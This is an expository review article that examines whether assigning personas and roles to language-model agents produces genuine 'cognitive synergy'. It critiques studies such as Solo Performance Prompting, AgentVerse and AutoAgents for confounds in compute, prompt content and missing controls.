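# Do assigned personas and roles improve the collective reasoning of language-model agents?

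## Agents, roles and the meaning of synergy

A large language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. A multi-agent system runs several copies of such a model on the same problem. Each copy has its own instructions, the copies exchange messages, and a rule turns the exchange into one answer. Since 2023, when frameworks such as CAMEL and AutoGen appeared, designers have usually given the copies different roles. One might plan, another criticise, and another answer as a historian would. Designers often report that the team reasons better than a single copy. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) attributes the gains of a family of these systems to "fusing multiple specialized perspectives", an effect often called cognitive synergy. It is harder to tell whether the roles cause the gains, because a team also makes more calls to the model and often has more tools.

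### From a prompt to an agent

On its own, a language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and returns a continuation, keeping nothing between calls. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe such models as "stateless response generators", with no lasting memory and no way to act on the world.

A programmer makes an agent by wrapping a language model in ordinary code that runs in a loop. The code puts together a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, the task and the conversation so far. It calls the model, reads the reply, carries out any action specified in the reply (such as a web search), adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. In their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call this code the harness and define an agent as a model plus a harness.

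*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) represents each agent in a team as a triple $(b_i, p_i, \tau_i)$, where $b_i$ is the underlying model, $p_i$ the system prompt (the standing instructions) and $\tau_i$ the set of tools. In most current teams, all agents have the same $b$ and differ only in their prompts, their tools and their place in the sequence of work.

A persona is an identity that the prompt gives to an agent. It doesn't add to what the model has learned, because that knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and a prompt doesn't change them. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, ran discussions among up to eight agents and gave each a profile with a personality ("Skeptical"), core beliefs ("Precision outweighs speed") and an area of expertise ("Logical Reasoning").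 All the agents had identical parameters, so the agent assigned expertise in logic had learned no more logic than the one assigned expertise in data interpretation.

The profile changes the text from which the model predicts its next words, and so which parts of its knowledge are likely to come out. A model may fail to bring up a fact under one prompt, then produce it under another. But no persona supplies a fact that the parameters lack. Two copies of a model with the same prompt may also give different answers by chance, because a model usually draws each word at random from the likely candidates.

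### Persona, role and capability

The word "role" covers at least three things in this literature. Take a reviewer in a team that writes software.

A reviewer agent's prompt may assign it a persona, such as "You are a meticulous senior engineer," without specifying its task. Or it may assign only a function in the team's division of labour, such as reading the code and listing its errors. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) assign functions without biographies. Their "Fact Extractor" picks out the key entities, constraints and intermediate facts in a question, and their "Skeptic" points to pitfalls and alternative readings.

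The harness may instead let only the reviewer run the test suite, and may hold back the code until the reviewer approves it. This capability does not depend on the wording of the prompt. If "You are the reviewer" were deleted, the agent would still see test results that its teammates do not. Qi and colleagues make a similar distinction between teams whose members differ only in their prompts and teams whose members differ in reasoning ability, in the information they can observe or in the actions they may take.

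It helps to distinguish persona (an agent's identity), role (its function) and capability (what the harness grants and enforces), because they are often combined in practice. Van Duijn and colleagues, for example, describe a role as a persona, an objective and an interaction protocol. Designers likewise put persona, role, skills and duties into a single block of text, the agent profile. If an experiment deletes the whole profile and the score drops, we can't tell which part mattered.

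### Common arrangements

Four ways of organising a team come up again and again.

- A pipeline runs its agents in a fixed order, and each works on what the previous one handed over. In MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company, a product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design and engineers write the code.
- In a multi-agent debate the agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise over one or more rounds. Some versions make two agents argue opposite sides while a judge steers them towards a final answer.
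- Parallel experts all receive the full question at once and work on it without seeing one another's output. An aggregator, usually one more call to the model, then reads what they wrote and composes the final answer.
- One model can also play every part, writing the planner's lines and then the critic's within a single conversation. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, did this with a method by the name of Solo Performance Prompting.

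*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* gives a short proof that one instance of a model, switching system prompts at each turn, can reproduce the behavior of a team of agents that all run on that model. At every step, the model receives the same history and instructions in both set-ups, so each possible next message has the same probability. By induction, the full transcripts have the same distribution.

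The proof assumes that tools give the same result for the same input, that the choice of who speaks next depends only on the visible record, and that both set-ups pick words by a deterministic rule or share their random numbers. It also assumes that every agent sees the common history, so it covers a team whose members hold private information only if the single instance hides the same text at the same moments. Where these conditions hold, the number of agents cannot by itself explain why a team does well.

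### What a team has to beat

One baseline is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The instruction can be as simple as "think step by step". It helps on many reasoning problems because the model predicts each step from text that includes the earlier ones. This behaviour is now largely built into models. Qi and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, which learned through reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning in which it checks its own work and abandons approaches that fail. Teams of agents are therefore now compared with a single agent that reasons at length without being prompted to.

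The other baseline is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which samples many independent answers from one model and takes the most common one. If a model gets a certain yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time with five samples and about 85% with 25. If the model gets the question right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time. Voting therefore favors the answer the model is already more likely to give, whether or not it is correct. It also needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays.

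Majority voting is an awkward baseline for agent teams because it uses no roles or conversation. Five "experts" who answer separately and then vote are just five samples with personas added. If the personas help, that team should beat a majority vote over five samples without them.

### Where "cognitive synergy" comes from

The phrase "cognitive synergy" reached language-model research from two largely unrelated sources. One is Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence, who proposed it in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009) as a principle that any system might have to obey to reach general intelligence with a feasible amount of computing. In his account, a mind needs different mechanisms for different kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and episodes. Each mechanism alone faces a combinatorial explosion, where the possibilities multiply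 faster than any search can cover them, and the other mechanisms help it overcome this.

Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) later formalized this using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. It defines what it means for a process to be stuck, then defines synergy as a relation between processes that can help each other when they get stuck. The processes all belong to one system and differ by design.

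The other source is the psychology of small groups, where researchers measure synergy by comparing the group's score with the scores its members get alone. *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* (Curşeu, Meslec and colleagues, 2015) belongs to this tradition.

Wang and colleagues cite both lines of work for the general idea that different processes and individuals do better when they combine what they have, but this idea leaves out why combining helps. Goertzel's processes help each other because they work in different ways, and students help each other partly because they know different things. Copies of one model start with neither advantage, so their prompts have to create the difference.

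### Weak and strong synergy

Two definitions from the group research carry over directly. Let the members score $s_1, \dots, s_n$ when they work alone, and let the team score $S$. The team shows weak synergy if $S$ is higher than the average of the $s_i$, and strong synergy if $S$ is higher than the largest of them. Say three members score 50, 60 and 70, and together they score 65. The average is 60, so the team has weak synergy. It does not have strong synergy, because one of its members would have scored 70 alone. (Information theory has a separate use of the word, for what several signals reveal only jointly.)

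Weak synergy is a low bar, because anyone who knew which member was best could ask that member alone. Often nobody knows this in advance, though, and then a team that reliably beats its average member is useful.

Human groups often fail to achieve strong synergy, which means beating their best member. Curşeu and colleagues gave 148 students ten problems from research on decision biases, first alone and then in 38 groups. Thirteen groups did worse than their average member, 18 beat the average but not their best member, and only seven beat their best member. These counts are imprecise because the ten problems formed an unreliable scale (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.43, where researchers usually want 0.7 or more). Some "best members" were probably just lucky, which made them harder for their groups to beat. However, every member had already tried the problems once, which may have helped the groups.

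An earlier experiment by an overlapping team had a similar result. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) had 48 groups of about three students rank twelve items by their value for survival after a plane crash in the Canadian cold, and scored each ranking by its closeness to an expert one. Across four different sets of instructions about how to decide, the average group scored 0.21 points below the mean of its members and 5.50 points below its best member.

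### When every member is the same model

With identical models, the two definitions of synergy are equivalent. If three copies each score 60 alone, the average and the best are both 60, so a team that scores 65 meets the definition of strong synergy. But the team used three copies' worth of computation, plus whatever the discussion required, while each 60 came from a single copy.

Researchers can give a single model everything a team of models had, a control that is rarely possible with human groups. Tran and Kiela do this by fixing a total budget $B$ of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model generates while reasoning before it answers. The single agent may spend all of $B$ in one call, while each step of a $k$-step pipeline gets $B/k$. With a budget of 6,000 tokens, three workers would get 2,000 each and the lone agent all 6,000. If the lone agent then scores 66, it outperforms the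 team that scored 65, even though that team beat every one of its members.

Studies measure the budget differently. Tran and Kiela count only thinking tokens, leaving out prompts and final answers. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* counts the dollar cost of everything the model reads and writes. The gap between the two measures can be large because agents in a group conversation keep rereading it. In the discussions that Li and colleagues ran, token use grew with the square of the number of agents. Counting only thinking tokens leaves out this rereading, so it favours teams more than counting the full dollar cost does.

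Van Duijn and colleagues warn that beating a single query "does not establish collective intelligence". The improvement may come from the collaboration, but it may also come from the coordination rules, useful instructions in the role descriptions, or the extra computation.

Researchers explain the reported gains from agent teams in three main ways. Some, such as Wang and colleagues, hold that distinct personas and roles draw out different knowledge and criticism, and that the exchange produces more than any one of them would alone. Tran and Kiela argue that, on questions that require linking several facts, teams win mostly by using more computation, and that the advantage disappears when a single agent can use as much. A middle position is that a role helps only when it adds something a plain prompt lacks, such as a procedure to follow, information the other agents do not have, or the authority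 to reject an answer.

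## How agent profiles are written, by hand and by a stronger model

At first, people wrote agent profiles by hand. CAMEL (2023) uses a template written by its designers to pair an agent playing a user, who gives instructions, with one playing an assistant, who carries them out. ChatDev (2023) imitates a software company, and its designers fixed the roles in advance, from chief executive to tester. Anyone can read and correct handwritten profiles, but someone has to understand the task well enough to write them, and has to start again for the next task. Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *AgentVerse*, observed that people still wrote most role descriptions, and doubted that this would scale to varied and intricate problems.

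The alternative is to let a model do the casting. The systems differ in detail, but the steps are roughly these:

1. A language model receives a question, or a description of a type of task such as school mathematics or coding.
2. It names the experts who would be useful.
3. It writes a profile for each of them.
4. The harness puts each profile into the prompt of one agent, and the team starts work.

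A stronger, more expensive model than the one running the agents can write the profiles, because the harness may call it only once while the agents exchange many messages. Often the model writing the profiles isn't stronger, though, and several of the best-known papers used one model for everything.

### One expert for each question

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, worked with a single model rather than a team, but theirs is the clearest early recipe for generated profiles. They prepared three example pairs, each an instruction with a description of the ideal person to answer it, and edited the descriptions by hand. They put these pairs in front of a new instruction $q$, and the model continued the pattern with a new description $e_q$:

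$$e_q = \mathrm{LLM}(\{q_1, e_{q_1}\} \oplus \{q_2, e_{q_2}\} \oplus \{q_3, e_{q_3}\} \oplus q)$$

Here $\oplus$ joins texts end to end. In a second call, the model received $e_q$ followed by $q$ and generated the answer. GPT-3.5 handled both calls for about 52,000 instructions.

Xu and colleagues compared these answers with answers to the bare instruction and answers to a prompt that added one fixed sentence telling the model to imagine being an expert in the field. Answers averaged 108.4 words with the bare instruction, 108.7 with the fixed sentence, and 138.3 with the tailored profiles. On 500 sampled instructions, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the tailored answer 48.5% of the time and the answer to the bare instruction 23% of the time.

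That measures preference, not correctness. The judge's prompt listed "level of details" among the qualities to rate, so longer answers had an advantage whether or not they were more accurate. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) measured accuracy on reasoning benchmarks instead and found an average gain of 1% from expert prompts, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

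### Recruiting a team

AgentVerse applied the idea to teams. A recruiter agent reads the goal and writes a set of expert descriptions, and the harness starts one agent for each description.

A school mathematics problem shows how little text this can involve. (The question and the profiles here are invented, but the prompts around them are AgentVerse's.) A bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells three quarters of them and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does it fill? The recruiter's prompt presents the model as the leader of a group, gives the problem, and requests a bare list of people without reasons. If it may recruit two, the model might reply:

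1. a primary school teacher who is good at multi-step word problems
2. an accountant who is careful with fractions and remainders

Those two lines are the complete profiles of the teacher and the accountant. The harness pastes each one after the words "You are" in a reviewer's prompt. The rest of the prompt is the same for every reviewer and asks it to double-check the proposed solution, criticise it, then write out a correct one step by step. The solver, the agent that gives the final answer, gets no persona. Its prompt begins with a request to solve the problem.

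Under the ExpertPrompting recipe the same question might produce something much longer:

> You are a mathematics teacher with long experience of word problems about quantities. You first find the total, then subtract what the shop sold, and divide only what is left. You know that the most common mistake is to divide the amount sold.

An agent with this profile has only three calculations left to do (96 rolls, 24 left over, 4 bags) and a warning about the wrong answer, 12. If it beats an agent with a plain prompt, either the teacher or the recipe could be the reason.

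AgentVerse can also change its experts between rounds. An evaluator agent scores the team's answer, and if the answer fails, the evaluator's advice goes back to the recruitment stage, which can then choose a different team. The printed prompts only partly match this description. The recruiter's prompt for tool-using tasks has a slot for advice, but those for mathematics, coding, dialogue and constrained writing contain only the task and the number of people to recruit, so the recruiter would get no new information in a second round.

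Chen, Su and colleagues compared a single chain-of-thought agent with the AgentVerse framework, run with either one agent making the decisions ("Solo") or several ("Group"). The table gives scores in per cent.

| Task | Model | Chain of thought | Solo | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| School mathematics | GPT-4 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic grid puzzles | GPT-4 | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
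| Writing Python functions | GPT-3.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| Writing Python functions | GPT-4 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

On mathematics, adding agents erased most or all of the framework's gains. Roughly a tenth of the errors came from an agent that had the right answer but gave it up after wrong criticism. This happened with GPT-3.5 but not with GPT-4. Because more reviewers produced more wrong criticism, the designers capped mathematics teams at two agents.

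None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the profiles. Solo already includes recruitment, so comparing it with Group measures the effect of the number of agents. Solo adds recruitment, execution and evaluation to chain of thought all at once. The paper's Minecraft experiments come closest to testing a team without distinct personas. Their designers skipped recruitment and described every agent as "an experienced Minecraft player". Those agents still divided the work and helped one another, but there was no team of varied experts to compare them with.

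### Profiles that come with a plan

*AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses more detailed profiles and adds agents to review the choice of team. A Planner drafts the team, writing each agent a prompt (expertise, goal and constraints), a further description, a set of tools and some suggestions, which may include steps to follow. An Agent Observer checks for missing parts, redundant experts and poor matches with the task. The Planner also writes an execution plan that assigns every step to an agent and states its inputs and expected output, and a Plan Observer reviews the plan. Planning and review run for at most three rounds before the team starts work.

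The observers' comments can considerably change which agents the Planner proposes. For a Tetris game, the Planner alone tended to propose only programmers, but after the observers commented, it added experts in game design, interface design and testing.

GPT-4 ran every agent, and the paper reports two main tests. On 80 open-ended questions, an automatic judge preferred the team's answers to those of GPT-4 alone 76.3% of the time, while human volunteers did so 62.5% of the time. The other test was the trivia task from Wang and colleagues, in which a model writes a story that must include the answers to several trivia questions. With five questions per story, a plain GPT-4 prompt got 74.6% of the answers in, Solo Performance Prompting 79.9% and AutoAgents 82.0%. (Adding ExpertPrompting-style profiles to Solo Performance Prompting gave 79.1%, slightly less than using bare persona names.)

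Chen, Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The full version scored 90 and the version without observers scored 87, which they describe as a marked reduction. But the test had 20 stories with five trivia questions each, so the difference was three answers out of 100. They did not test a version that kept the plan but dropped the expert identities.

### Profile pools

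Writing new profiles for every question takes a lot of work when a benchmark has thousands of questions. Papers on how agents should communicate usually generate one pool of profiles for each type of task and reuse it. These papers don't focus on the profiles and describe them in a sentence or so.

*Cut the Crap* (2024), which introduces AgentPrune, a method that deletes unhelpful message channels between agents, uses GPT-4 to generate a different profile for each agent. *G-Designer* (2024), which trains a small network to decide which agents should exchange messages, also uses GPT-4 to generate pools of agent profiles, citing Wang and colleagues for the claim that distinct personas "can enhance cognitive synergy". The main results in both papers are for teams of GPT-4 agents, so the model generating the profiles was no stronger than the agents using them, though it was stronger in the tests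 with GPT-3.5 agents.

*Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reuses AgentPrune's roles for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects. The roles are Knowledgeable Expert, Critic, Mathematician, Psychologist, Historian, Doctor, Lawyer, Economist and Programmer. Agents take roles by cycling through this list, regardless of the question. A team of five that starts at the top has a historian and a mathematician but no doctor, even for a question about medicine.

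The single-model comparisons in *G-Designer* are also hard to use as evidence about profiles, because the profiled teams differed from the baselines in other ways. They had five agents instead of one, and a sampling temperature of 1, which makes outputs vary, instead of 0. Their scores also depended heavily on how the agents were connected. On MMLU, plain GPT-4 scored 82.1%, five profiled agents arranged in a star, with one at the centre, scored 80.8%, and five in G-Designer's learned arrangement scored 84.5%.

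*RCR-Router* (2025), a method for deciding which parts of a shared memory each agent should see, uses a more careful version of this practice. A model receives the benchmark's description, its objective, the available tools and some general principles, such as separating planning from verification, and proposes the roles. The experimenters merge duplicates, freeze the roles before testing and give the same ones to every method in the comparison. Freezing the roles prevents anyone from tuning them on the test questions. Since every method uses the same roles, differences between methods come from the routing, and the experiment can't show whether the roles help.

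### Later systems

In *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety, and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (2024), the model invents several experts for each question, answers as each of them, merges the answers and then picks the best from the merged and individual versions. *AutoAgent* (2025), a different system from AutoAgents, starts with a user's description of the agent they want, usually about a sentence long. A profiling agent turns this into a structured specification, and the system also writes and debugs the code for any new tools.

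*Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) goes further and lets the pool of roles change with experience. Its system, SERO, starts with a pool that people designed. As SERO works through training tasks, a small trained controller chooses whether to add a role, remove one or do nothing, and a language model writes the text of any new role. SERO keeps an edit only if the new pool still covers the necessary skills, can check its work and produces an answer in the right format, and only if the score on the current task rises.

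SERO also keeps a running estimate of what each role contributes. At intervals it runs a task $x$ with the whole pool $\mathcal{P}$ and again without role $r_i$, and takes the difference between the scores:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = s_x(F(x; \mathcal{P})) - s_x(F(x; \mathcal{P} \setminus \{r_i\}))$$

Here $F$ is the procedure that assembles a team and produces an answer, and $s_x$ scores that answer. The system then uses the averaged estimates to help decide which roles join the team for later questions and which to remove.

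The SERO paper is one of the few to compare model-written roles with a hand-designed pool. Across planning, table and olympiad problems, SERO scored higher on average than the same pipeline with the original pool frozen. The gain was 1.5 points on GPT-4o-mini, 9.4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.5 on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen, a hand-designed arrangement of agents beat SERO by 0.7 points. When the system chose its edits at random, its average fell below the frozen pool's on all three models, although those runs varied a lot.

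The ablation suggests that most of SERO's gain came from learning which roles to use and when, and only a small part from the new roles. Freezing only the pool of roles lowered scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the benchmark, while removing the contribution estimates lowered them by 1.4 to 13.2. SERO used about 7,500 tokens per question, compared with 1,200 for a single chain-of-thought answer and 3,600 for a majority vote over three.

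The next table shows what four of these papers compared their generated profiles with.

| Source | When the model writes profiles | Hand-written cast | Generic expert prompt | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | For each question | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chen, Su and colleagues | For each question, and again after a failed round | No | No | Only with the rest of the framework also removed |
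| Chen, Dong and colleagues | For each question, with revisions before work starts | No | No | Only with the rest of the framework also removed |
| Ge and Guo | For each benchmark, with revisions during training | Yes | No | Only with the rest of the framework also removed |

### What a profile carries besides an identity

Even a clean comparison between a generated profile and no profile would be hard to interpret, because the profile often includes help with the task.

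ExpertPrompting's own examples show this. In one of the three pairs, the instruction is to list five possible effects of deforestation. The matching profile describes an environmental scientist and then mentions five effects: habitat loss, greenhouse gases, water, soil erosion and disease. The profile therefore contains a complete answer, and the prompt uses it as a model for every other profile.

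For the instruction to describe the structure of an atom, GPT-3.5 wrote a profile of a physicist who knows that protons and neutrons form a central nucleus, that electrons orbit it in shells, and that electromagnetic and nuclear forces govern the atom. GPT-3.5's answer without the profile covered the nucleus and the shells but left out the forces. Its answer with the profile ended with a sentence about the forces, and the simplest explanation is that the profile had mentioned them.

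AutoAgents mostly gives its agents a method. For a story based on *The Lion King* that had to contain five trivia answers, the generated plan told a historical facts expert to answer the questions, a storytelling expert to build a story around the answers and a language expert to review it. A single agent with no persona could also settle the facts before writing, but the plain GPT-4 baseline didn't have that instruction.

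An agent's profile can also include tools. *G-Designer* assigns them by role, so a mathematical analyst might get Mathematica and a programmer a Python compiler.

This matters more when a stronger model writes the profiles. When a strong model reads a question and describes the ideal expert, it does some of the reasoning and passes the result to a weaker agent. This may be a good way to use an expensive model sparingly, but the gain would then come from the strong model's hints, which might work just as well without the expert profile.

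Profiles written before the question is known can't contain its answer, though they can still contain general methods. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) uses profiles written in advance for a model answering alone. It compares no role, a generic expert and two ways of retrieving a suitable expert from a collection of 38 prompts.

The control for custom-written profiles would be to remove the identity and keep the rest of the text. The atom profile would become a few lines of notes about nuclei, shells and forces, and the bakery profile would become a three-step recipe. If agents given only this text do as well as agents given the full profiles, the identity adds nothing. None of the four papers in the table ran this control.

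## The case that differentiated roles produce synergy

Wang and colleagues argue that personas help because naming a specialist in a prompt brings out the relevant part of a model's knowledge. They describe models as jacks-of-all-trades with "a vast mixture of knowledge and characteristics". In one of their examples, a story has to mention the last song on the second album by the Taiwanese singer Jay Chou. GPT-4 made factual errors in the story when the prompt contained only the task. When the prompt also told it to bring in suitable participants, it wrote lines for a "Jay Chou Fan", who gave the right title, "An Jing" ("Silence").

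People who hold this view also expect different roles to catch different mistakes. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a panel of agents to judge written answers, and argues that the panel's members should differ because people read the same text differently. One referee might notice clumsy writing and another an unsupported claim. Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*, add that a model tends to stand by an answer it has already given. In their system a coordinating model calls experts one at a time, and each expert sees only what the coordinator passes on, so a checker that did not see the first attempt being made has "fresh eyes".

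Finally, agents with the same prompt and parameters have the same blind spots, so a second agent adds little. When Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made every agent a mathematics expert in *AgentGroupChat-V2*, adding agents did not raise the score, which they attribute to "similar viewpoints and redundant information".

If this is right, well-chosen personas should outperform generic ones within the same procedure, and extra agents should help only when they differ from the existing ones.

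### One model playing several people

The best-known evidence for this view, Solo Performance Prompting, comes from a single model rather than a team. The prompt contains a general instruction to identify participants and have them collaborate, followed by two worked examples and the task. GPT-4 responds with one long text in three stages.

1. Persona identification: the model lists the participants that the task needs. One is always "AI Assistant", the leader. The others depend on the task, and can be experts or members of the intended audience, such as a ten-year-old child.
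2. Brainstorming: the other participants offer facts and advice, each from their own point of view.
3. Iterative revision: the leader drafts an answer, the others criticise it, and the leader revises it until everyone is satisfied.

Wang and colleagues write the whole procedure as

$$y = \mathcal{M}\left(p_{spp} \,\|\, x \,\|\, z_p \,\|\, \{z_b^1, \dots, z_b^m\} \,\|\, \{z_s^0, z_f^1, \dots, z_f^m\}_{j=1..n}\right)$$

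Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\|$ joins texts end to end, $p_{spp}$ is the prompt, $x$ is the task and $y$ is the final answer. The model writes all the text between $x$ and $y$: the list of participants $z_p$, a brainstorming remark $z_b^i$ from each of the $m$ participants, the leader's draft $z_s^0$ and each participant's feedback $z_f^i$. Drafting and feedback repeat for $n$ rounds.

In the same notation, chain-of-thought prompting is $y = \mathcal{M}(p_{cot} \| x \| \{z_1, \dots, z_n\})$, where the $z_i$ are ordinary reasoning steps. Solo Performance Prompting is therefore a kind of chain of thought in which each step has a speaker and the steps follow a set order: advice, draft, criticism and revision. A gain over ordinary chain of thought could come from the speakers or from the order.

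The tests used three tasks:

- Trivia Creative Writing is the story task that AutoAgents also used, here with five or ten questions per story. Wang and colleagues picked questions that a small model had got wrong. A program counts how many of the right answers appear in the story and ignores the quality of the writing. There were 100 stories at each length.
- Codenames Collaborative consists of 50 word games. The model first plays a "spymaster", who gives a one-word hint for some target words, and then a guesser, who has to pick those words out of a longer list. For "kick" and "rope", the personas settled on the hint "jump", and the guesser found both words. Chain of thought produced the hint "sport", and the guesser chose "gear" and "kick".
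- Logic Grid Puzzle has 200 puzzles about who lives in which of several houses. The answer is a house number.

The table gives GPT-4's scores in per cent. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it once, without personas.

| Method | Trivia, 5 questions | Trivia, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Chain of thought | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
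| Self-Refine | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

The trivia result is solid. With ten questions per story, the lead over the plain prompt is 77 correct answers out of 1,000. With five questions, three repeated runs averaged 80.2%, against 74.4% for the plain prompt, and scores varied by only about a point between runs.

The other two leads are less reliable. Each score in the table averages two runs, one of which opened with the sentence "You are an AI assistant that helps people find information." On Codenames, Solo Performance Prompting beat the plain prompt by 82.5 to 74.5 with that sentence and lost by 75.5 to 76.3 without it. On the logic puzzles, it lost to chain of thought by 66.3 to 69.5 with the sentence and won by 70.4 to 62.1 without it. Its average lead over chain of thought was 2.5 points, or about five of the 200 puzzles.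 A single score on that many puzzles has a standard error of more than three points, so this lead could easily be chance.

The comparison also lacked a majority-voting baseline, although voting would have been easy on the logic puzzles, where every answer is a number. A conversation among several personas is usually longer than a chain of thought, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the personas from that of the extra text. Experiments with matched budgets were designed to separate the two effects.

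### Chosen personas against a generic expert

To test whether the choice of personas matters, Wang and colleagues ran a variant of the prompt that allowed only two participants, "AI Assistant" and "Expert", and kept the rest of the procedure. This version scored lower on every task, which they take as evidence that personas should be specific and chosen afresh for each problem.

Many of the generic expert's outputs were incomplete, however. GPT-4 sometimes stopped after the opening remarks, as if a user were meant to reply next. This happened in 37 of the 50 Codenames games when the prompt included the sentence about finding information, but never with the personas the model chose for itself. The fifth column of the next table adjusts for the unfinished outputs by dividing the generic expert's score by the share of outputs it finished.

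| Task | Opening sentence | Unfinished outputs, generic expert | Score, generic expert | Score on finished outputs | Score, chosen personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 5 questions | Yes | 18 of 100 | 66.1 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Trivia, 5 questions | No | 0 of 100 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Trivia, 10 questions | Yes | 16 of 100 | 70.5 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Trivia, 10 questions | No | 1 of 100 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
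| Codenames | Yes | 37 of 50 | 10.1 | 38.8 | 82.5 |
| Codenames | No | 4 of 50 | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.5 |
| Logic puzzles | Yes | 11 of 200 | 63.3 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Logic puzzles | No | 15 of 200 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 70.4 |

The adjustment assumes that unfinished outputs scored zero and that their tasks were no harder than the rest. If an unfinished story still mentioned a few answers, the adjusted figure is slightly too high.

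With that caution, the generic expert did as well as the chosen personas on the logic puzzles and on trivia with five questions. In the one trivia run where the generic expert finished everything, the gap was about one answer in 500. Wang and colleagues give examples where a "Film Expert" got a question right and the plain "Expert" got it wrong, but that run must have had almost as many cases of the reverse. The chosen personas kept a lead of one or two points on trivia with ten questions and a clearer lead on Codenames, though over only 50 games. So most of the gain on trivia seems to come from the procedure of advice, draft and criticism, with little from the specific identities.

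Adding a written profile for each participant slightly lowered the score on trivia with five questions and lowered scores on the other tasks by 1.7 to 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a specific name is probably enough to bring out the relevant knowledge. This fits their theory, but it doesn't support the systems that use a strong model to write long profiles.

The worked examples in the prompt may matter too. The first is the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A "Math Expert" checks every operation, rejects three wrong attempts and accepts the fourth. In the second, a poet, a computer scientist and a child help to write a poem about quantum computers. When Wang and colleagues removed the poem example, scores fell, though the method still did well. The chain-of-thought baseline had no worked examples, only an instruction such as "Solve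 the task step by step", so its prompt didn't show how to check and reject an answer.

### One trivia question or ten

The method scored about the same as the other prompting methods when the story needed the answer to only one trivia question. Its advantage appeared at five questions and grew at ten.

This counts against the idea that personas bring out unused knowledge. If naming a film expert makes a film fact easier to retrieve, it should help with a film question asked alone as much as with one asked among ten. The pattern looks more like an effect of organisation, in which the model works out the facts before it starts the story, as with the AutoAgents plan. The chain-of-thought prompt is an instruction to plan and then write, so the model may plan the plot without working out any of the facts.

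A defender could reply that the subject of a single question is obvious, and that a persona becomes useful only when one prompt covers ten subjects. A prompt without personas that tells the model to answer every question before writing could test this. Wang and colleagues did not include such a baseline, but they acknowledge the gap and call for experiments "to quantify the impact of having a persona or not".

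Much of this literature has the same gap. *Principled Personas* (2025) reviewed papers that use personas to improve performance and found that several lacked a no-persona control, while others made unequal comparisons, such as using a stronger model to process the personas' answers. Of 21 papers, 15 tested only OpenAI's models.

### Other models and other tasks

Solo Performance Prompting did not help GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, a smaller open model with 13 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues describe cognitive synergy as an ability that emerges only in models about as capable as GPT-4, and compare this to children starting pretend play at two or three. Llama 2's failures had a simpler cause, since it often listed the participants and stopped before the conversation that was supposed to help.

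Sandwar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Town Hall Debate Prompting*, found a similar split among newer models. They adapted the method so that one model plays several personas through three rounds of debate and a vote. They tested it on 200 logic puzzles in which the model has to fill in a whole grid. With five personas, the share of puzzles solved changed as follows:

| Model | Chain of thought | Five debating personas |
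|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.5 | 14.0 |

The eight-point gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet amounts to about 16 puzzles. Sandwar and colleagues emphasise a larger gain for GPT-4o, from 36% to 49% of grid cells correct. But 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were blank with chain-of-thought prompting, against 0.8% with personas, so most of that gain probably comes from producing an answer at all. They ran more than 30 evaluations with different numbers of personas and reported the number that did best, which favours their method. The final vote is only nominal because one model writes all five ballots after reading the same debate, whereas majority voting counts independent samples. They did not compare the two, and they too leave the effect of the personas for future work.

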